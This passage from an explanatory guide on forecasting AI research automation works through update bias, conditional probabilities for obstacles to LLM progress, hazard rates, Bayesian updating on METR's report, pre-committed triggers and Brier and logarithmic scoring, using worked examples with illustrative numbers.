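Tadepalli thinks that people reacted too strongly to METR's report and calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Forecasters can check for this bias by asking whether they can predict which way their next update will go, which they should not be able to do. Suppose someone at 40% sees an even chance that the next report will raise their forecast to 60%. The only other possible result must then lower it to 20%. If that result would instead leave it at 40%, their forecast should already be 50%.

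A run of updates towards earlier dates doesn't prove bias, however, because unbiased forecasters should also update that way if automation really is coming soon. Small moves in the other direction are also easy to miss. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance of major news that would raise a forecast from 40% to 58%. If no such news comes, the forecast should fall to 38% (0.1 × 58% + 0.9 × 38% = 40%). A forecaster could make these updates correctly for years, but people are far more likely to write a post about an 18-point rise than a two-point fall.

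Some forecasters have published updates in both directions. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that progress that year had probably been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, despite large increases in reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project found that progress was slower than in *AI 2027*.

Mowshowitz instead explains the large moves in November by saying that many were months overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying that their research was speeding up, so METR's report should not have been such a shock. If so, the new forecasts could be about right even though the old ones changed too slowly.

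Forecasters can check themselves by asking how they would have reacted if METR had found that Anthropic's progress was only 1.1 times as fast as before. Anyone who would have dismissed that result as noise should not have changed their forecast much in response to a result of 2 times. Forecasters can also ask how much they changed their forecasts in response to opposing evidence, such as Google DeepMind's success in catching up, or the modest amount of computing power that OpenAI's researchers would give up for the latest models. Those who made no change need a reason to think this evidence is uninformative.

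## Combining the judgements, then updating and scoring them

A forecaster who has judged each obstacle separately still needs to combine those judgements into one set of probabilities that adds up to 100%. The worked example below follows an imaginary forecaster from the separate judgements to a final score. Its inputs are illustrative, except those supplied by a named forecaster.

### From three doubts to one estimate

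The forecaster gives LLM-based systems a 90% chance of overcoming the limits on agency and reliability, an 85% chance of achieving continual learning or working around the lack of it, and an 80% chance of acquiring enough research judgement. LLMs count as adequate if they would meet the model question's standard by the end of 2040 without a major slowdown, and are otherwise counted as having plateaued.

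Multiplying the three figures gives a 61% chance that LLMs are adequate, and so a 39% chance of a plateau. This is correct only if the obstacles are independent, meaning that overcoming one doesn't change the chance of overcoming the others. But all three depend partly on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to work that is hard to check. A system that notices its own mistakes during a long project would probably also keep better notes and drop bad experiments sooner.

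The forecaster should therefore estimate how likely LLMs are to overcome each obstacle if they have already overcome the earlier ones. Suppose LLMs have a 90% chance of overcoming the limits on agency. If they do, the chance for continual learning rises to 92%, and if they manage both, the chance for research judgement rises to 88%. The chance that they overcome all three is then 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.88, or 73%, which leaves 27% for a plateau.

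These higher figures also imply lower chances if LLMs fail at another capability. If the overall chance for continual learning is still 85%, it must be only 22% if agency falls short (0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 22% = 85%). By the same reasoning, the chance for research judgement must be about 41% if LLMs fail at either of the others. A forecaster who finds 22% too pessimistic should choose a figure below 92%.

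The chance of a plateau depends a lot on how much the obstacles overlap. With the same 90%, 85% and 80%, it could be as high as 45% if no two obstacles ever stopped LLMs together, or as low as 20% if they overlapped as much as possible.

*The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes a case of this mistake. The forecaster Nate Silver listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which put Trump's chance of winning below 2%. After Trump had done the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Getting that far was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so the probability of each remaining step should have been raised well above 50%.

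Listing many separate ways for something to happen can make it look too likely, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. LLMs plateau if any one obstacle holds, so every doubt on the list makes a plateau look more likely. Ten independent doubts of 10% each give a 65% chance, even though none looks serious alone. A sceptic could also inflate the figure by splitting research judgement into choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results, then doubting each separately.

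### Obstacles that nobody has listed

A list of obstacles can also be too short. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini expected something fundamental to stop LLMs from improving exponentially, but had "no earthly idea" what it would be. He wrote this in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), a week before starting a job at Anthropic.

Carlini compares LLMs to the American space programme. NASA's funding grew about 40-fold in its first seven years, but within another five years its share of government spending had halved, and it never recovered. Somebody in 1965 who listed only the engineering obstacles to a Moon base would have missed the most important obstacle, which was funding.

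Suppose the forecaster gives a 95% chance that no unlisted obstacle will stop LLMs. That lowers the 73% to 69%. But LLMs might also take over AI research without overcoming all three listed obstacles, for instance by running a huge number of agents and keeping whatever raised the score. If that has a 15% chance of working when LLMs fail at one of the three, the calculation becomes:

0.95 × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.15) = 0.73

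The two corrections cancel out, so the forecaster keeps 27% for a plateau. They won't always cancel. Someone who gave only an 80% chance that there is no unlisted obstacle would get 38%.

### Adding the dates

The forecaster next estimates how soon LLMs would succeed if they are adequate, using hazard rates of 30% for 2027 and 2028, 25% for 2029 and 20% for 2030. The rates fall because spending on chips cannot keep growing as fast as it does now. The AI Futures Project likewise expects computing power and the human research workforce to grow more slowly in later years.

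| Year | Hazard rate if LLMs are adequate | Chance that adequate LLMs have not yet succeeded by the end of the year | Overall chance of success by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 70% | 22% |
| 2028 | 30% | 49% | 37% |
| 2029 | 25% | 37% | 46% |
| 2030 | 20% | 29% | 52% |

The last column is 73% of the difference between 100% and the third column. By the end of 2030, the chance of success is 52%, the chance that LLMs are adequate but late is 21%, and the chance of a plateau is 27%.

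The earlier estimate, based on the trend in time horizons, gave a starting probability of 40% for the same event, 12 points lower than this one. The gap arises mostly because the earlier estimate gave a system with a one-year horizon only a 50% chance of being able to do the research, while this one gives LLMs a 73% chance of being adequate. A forecaster who trusted both methods equally could settle on about 46%. Because both methods are reasonable, the gap is also a reason not to take either result too literally.

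Another check is to compare these numbers with published forecasts. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 not far below 50%. A forecaster who gives a plateau a 27% chance would need a hazard rate of 62% for 2027 to reach even 45%. Mowshowitz also writes that if nobody slows AI down, it would be "surprising to me but not shocking" to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. If that means a 15% chance, Mowshowitz can hardly give a plateau more than 15%, because almost any plateau would leave the world without a SAR at the end of 2028. The imaginary forecaster gives a 63% chance of no SAR by that date.

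### Adding other methods and a slowdown

These figures assume that no other kind of AI reaches the milestone first and that nobody slows development down. The earlier count of past changes implied a 12% chance that people would invent something as important as the transformer early enough to develop it by the end of 2030, and the invention would also have to reach the milestone. The forecaster gives another method a 6% chance of reaching it by the deadline if LLMs don't, and a 2% chance of reaching it first if LLMs would have met the deadline.

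To estimate the chance of a slowdown, the forecaster starts with FutureSearch's 20% chance of a binding legal restriction by 2031. Many such restrictions would be too weak to meet the model question's threshold, but companies might also slow down voluntarily. The forecaster therefore gives a 15% chance of a slowdown or shock that meets the threshold. If one occurs, the forecaster gives LLMs a 30% chance of succeeding by the end of 2030 and another method a 2% chance.

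| Outcome | LLMs alone considered | Other methods added | Slowdown added |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM-based system succeeds by the end of 2030 | 52% | 51% | 47% |
| Another method gets there first | | 4% | 4% |
| LLMs are adequate but late | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| Plateau | 27% | 25% | 22% |
| A slowdown or shock prevents success by the deadline | | | 10% |

To account for the slowdown, the forecaster adds 85% of each figure in the previous column to 15% of the corresponding figure for a world with a slowdown. For LLM success, for example, this is 0.85 × 51% + 0.15 × 30%, or about 47%.

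The plateau outcome falls from 27% to 22% because in some cases where LLMs are inadequate, another method succeeds or a slowdown comes first, and the question's rules count those cases as other outcomes. The forecaster hasn't become more optimistic about LLMs, so the 27% is still the right figure to update when new evidence about them arrives.

### What more years without success would mean

Every year that passes without success makes a plateau more likely. Let p be the starting probability of a plateau and S(t) the chance that adequate LLMs have not yet succeeded by time t. If LLMs are going to plateau, they are certain not to have succeeded by then, so this case contributes p × 1 to the chance of seeing no success. If they are adequate, the contribution is (1 − p) × S(t). The probability of a plateau, once no success has come, is the first contribution divided by the total:

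P(plateau, given no success by t) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × S(t))

Equivalently, the absence of success has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ S(t) in favour of a plateau.

| If LLMs have not succeeded by the end of | Likelihood ratio for a plateau | Chance of a plateau | Chance of success in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 27% | 22% |
| 2027 | 1.4 | 35% | 20% |
| 2028 | 2.0 | 43% | 14% |
| 2029 | 2.7 | 50% | 10% |
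| 2030 | 3.4 | 56% | Depends on the 2031 hazard rate |

The chance of success in the next year falls from 22% to 20% after 2027 because the forecaster has become less sure that LLMs are adequate. The hazard rate for adequate LLMs is still 30%.

Failure is weaker evidence for someone who expected slow progress. If every hazard rate were halved, four years without success would raise the chance of a plateau to only 39%. The formula also needs adjusting for a slowdown. If governments stopped training throughout 2028, the hazard rate that year would be close to zero, and a year without success would give almost no evidence about LLMs.

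We can test Clark's claim that failure by the end of 2028 would reveal a fundamental deficiency in the same way. Clark puts the probability of success by then at 60% or more, which leaves at most 40% for failure. If that 40% is split equally between a plateau and LLMs that are merely late, failure would make a plateau only 50% likely. Clark's conclusion follows only if a plateau accounts for nearly all of the 40%.

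Signs of slower progress can also make the timing less certain. The AI Futures Project expects to become less confident in that case, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

### Updating on the evidence of faster research

Suppose the forecaster chose the 27% before reading METR's report on Anthropic. The odds of a plateau are 27 to 73, or 0.37. If METR's findings were three times as likely with adequate LLMs as with a plateau, the odds fall to 0.12 and the chance of a plateau to 11%. If the findings were only 1.5 times as likely, the chance falls to 20%.

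| Likelihood ratio in favour of adequate LLMs | Example of what it assumes | Chance of a plateau | Success by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Findings equally likely either way | 27% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 60% likely if adequate, 40% if not | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 60% likely if adequate, 20% if not | 11% | 63% |

Cotra calls the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, but Tadepalli thinks "people are updating too quickly". Neither gives a likelihood ratio for a plateau. A ratio of 1.5 is easier to defend than 3, because most of METR's findings would also be fairly likely if a plateau were coming.

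The report may justify a larger change to the hazard rates. Raising the 2027 and 2028 rates from 30% to 40%, while leaving the chance of a plateau at 27%, also gives a 57% chance of success by the end of 2030. But it raises the chance of success in 2027 from 22% to 29%, while the ratio of 1.5 raises it only to 24%. A forecaster can make both changes, as long as each reflects a different aspect of the evidence.

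Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. If someone gives a ratio of 1.5 each to the faster rise in Anthropic's index, the staff's reports of uplift and the growing share of research led by AI, the product is 3.4, which lowers the chance of a plateau to 10%. But all three describe the same speed-up at the same company. Once we know the index has risen twice as fast, large reported uplifts might be about 90% likely whether or not a plateau is coming. In that case, the reports add a ratio of only 1, which doesn't change the forecast further.

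Commentary that repeats METR's figures, such as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), shouldn't count as new evidence either. Mowshowitz made only minor updates in November, having already made the major ones.

Double counting can also happen earlier in the calculation. If the forecaster raised the figure for research judgement from 75% to 80% because of METR's report, the 27% already includes some of the report's effect. The simplest way to avoid this is to keep a dated list of every piece of evidence and the input it changed.

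Repeated surprises can count as separate evidence if the forecaster updates expectations after each one. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt explained that two models beating expectations in late 2025 wasn't much of an update in itself, because some models are bound to be larger jumps than others. It was more informative when the next models also beat the new, higher expectations. If Greenblatt had kept the old expectations, the second surprise would mostly have repeated the first.

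### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the estimate before METR's report. Research judgement has the widest range because the evidence about it is the weakest.

| Input | Range tried | Chance of a plateau | Success by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and reliability | 75% to 97% | 39% to 21% | 43% to 55% |
| Continual learning, given agency | 75% to 98% | 41% to 22% | 42% to 55% |
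| Research judgement, given both | 60% to 97% | 50% to 20% | 35% to 57% |
| Overlap between the three | None to the most possible | 39% to 20% | 43% to 56% |
| Yearly hazard rates | Half to one and a half times | 27% throughout | 31% to 63% |

The hazard rates have the largest effect on the forecast for the 2030 deadline, moving it by 32 points. Mowshowitz points out that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when things happen. Research judgement matters most to whether LLMs will ever automate AI research, and the hazard rates have no effect on that forecast.

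Changing two inputs together has a larger effect. A forecaster who gave research judgement 60% and halved the hazard rates would put success by the end of 2030 at 21%, while one who chose 97% and the higher hazard rates would put it at 70%. Both could accept every measurement described so far. Raising the chance of a major slowdown from 15% to 40% would lower the final figure only from 47% to 42%.

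Someone who wants a better forecast should therefore look first for evidence about timing and about research judgement, such as a repeat of the trial by Kirgis and colleagues.

### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

Carlini advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit now to a specific line that LLMs won't cross, and to admit being wrong if LLMs cross it. Carlini did this in about 2021, expecting that networks trained to predict the next word would never write coherently for more than a few paragraphs. People who expect automation soon should likewise name something whose absence would lower their confidence.

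Sarma and colleagues propose revising the assumptions behind long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Agents had arguably met the first condition by spring 2026, when they did months of useful work on large software projects with little guidance. The second has not been met on the closest published measure, Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research in August.

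A trigger is more useful with a likelihood ratio. For each possible observation, the forecaster writes down how likely it is if LLMs are adequate and how likely it is if they will plateau. The table gives invented probabilities for observations by the end of 2027. The last two columns are calculated from a starting probability of 27%, using each observation alone.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | Chance if LLMs are adequate | Chance if they will plateau | Ratio if it happens | Plateau if it happens | Plateau if it doesn't |
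|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator confirms that AI chose, ran and correctly interpreted experiments that substantially improved a frontier model, without researchers' help | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 8% | 44% |
| The original authors accept a paper in a repeat of the open-ended research trial | 55% | 25% | 2.2 | 14% | 38% |
| People step in on fewer than one in ten of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 16% | 39% |
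| Google DeepMind reports reaching an alert level for AI research | 35% | 20% | 1.8 | 17% | 31% |
| Anthropic's index is still rising at twice its old pace | 65% | 45% | 1.4 | 20% | 37% |
| Anthropic estimates that AI leads more than half of its research | 85% | 60% | 1.4 | 21% | 50% |
| The 50% time horizon on well-specified software tasks passes a working year | 70% | 60% | 1.2 | 24% | 33% |

The time horizon has the smallest ratio because models could saturate METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without reaching human-level AI, as *METR Time Horizons* acknowledges. It may also be impossible to tell whether the observation has occurred if the relevant abilities keep getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues found.

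Some events would be more informative if they didn't happen. Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which Mowshowitz quotes, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027. So few people would be surprised if Claude's share of the research passed half by the end of the year, whether or not they expect a plateau. If it were still below half, the chance of a plateau would rise to 50%.

The two probabilities in each row also have to agree with the forecaster's overall expectation. For Google DeepMind, 0.73 × 35% + 0.27 × 20% is 31%, which matches FutureSearch's forecast for the same event. If the sum were 60%, the forecaster would have to change one of the probabilities or explain the disagreement with FutureSearch.

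Like the model question, each row needs exact wording and a named judge. If a company stops publishing a figure, the forecaster should drop the row instead of counting it as a "no". The company might have stopped because progress stalled, or because progress became too valuable to reveal.

A review every three months would suit this list. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if major changes arrive in the late 2020s. Between reviews, a forecaster can ignore most model releases, unless one settles an item on the list.

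### Scoring short-term questions

A forecast about a plateau may take until 2040 to settle, but a forecaster can score shorter questions much sooner. The two usual methods work as follows, where f is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (f − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln(the probability given to what actually happened)

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. A forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69 whether or not the event happens. Under both methods, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 70%, but 0.25 from exaggerating to 90%.

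The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for very confident mistakes. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% has a Brier score of 0.81, and one who gave it 1% has a slightly worse score of 0.98. Their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6. A forecaster who gave it 0% has an infinite logarithmic score, so forecasting "never" is very risky.

The imaginary forecaster competes with a bolder one on four questions about the end of 2027, with invented outcomes. The original forecaster's probabilities for the first three questions come from the table of observations, weighted 73% and 27%.

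| Question | Outcome | Forecaster | Brier | Log | Bolder forecaster | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Google DeepMind report reaching an alert level? | No | 31% | 0.10 | 0.37 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Does an evaluator confirm unaided research on a frontier model? | No | 48% | 0.23 | 0.65 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Does AI lead more than half of Anthropic's research? | Yes | 78% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.05 |
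| Does a SAR exist? | No | 22% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Average | | | 0.11 | 0.38 | | 0.31 | 0.82 |

The bolder forecaster does worse than someone who said 50% every time. But four questions are weak evidence, especially since one mistaken belief about the pace of progress could cause errors on several of them. If the true chance of each event were 22%, it would take about 20 independent questions to show with reasonable confidence that always saying 22% was better than always saying 60%. Showing that it was better than always saying 30% would take more than 400. Scores can reveal large errors within a few years, but they can't show whether 27% or 35% was the better estimate for a plateau.

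Probabilities on dated questions are still easier to grade than a scenario. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, progress was 58% to 66% of the predicted pace if they averaged over categories of prediction, 75% if they averaged over individual predictions, and 84% if they took the median of those predictions. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. A single grade can't show that the scenario overestimated the pace of progress on the first measure but underestimated the speed-up due to AI.

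Logarithmic scores can also update the forecast about a plateau. The forecaster scores the two hypotheses in the same way as people's forecasts, using the probability of each of the four outcomes under each hypothesis. Under the hypothesis that LLMs are adequate, the probabilities were 65%, 40%, 85% and 70%, for a total score of 1.87. Under the plateau hypothesis, they were 80%, 85%, 60% and 100%, for a total of 0.90. The difference is 0.97, so if the outcomes are independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of a plateau is e^0.97, or 2.6. This would raise the chance of a plateau from 27% to 49%.

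The right figure is probably lower, because the outcomes are correlated. If nobody has built a SAR by the end of 2027, it is also more likely that no evaluator will have confirmed unaided research and that Google DeepMind will have reported nothing. The forecaster should start with the absence of a SAR, which alone raises the chance of a plateau to 35%, and then estimate how much each of the other results adds given that absence.
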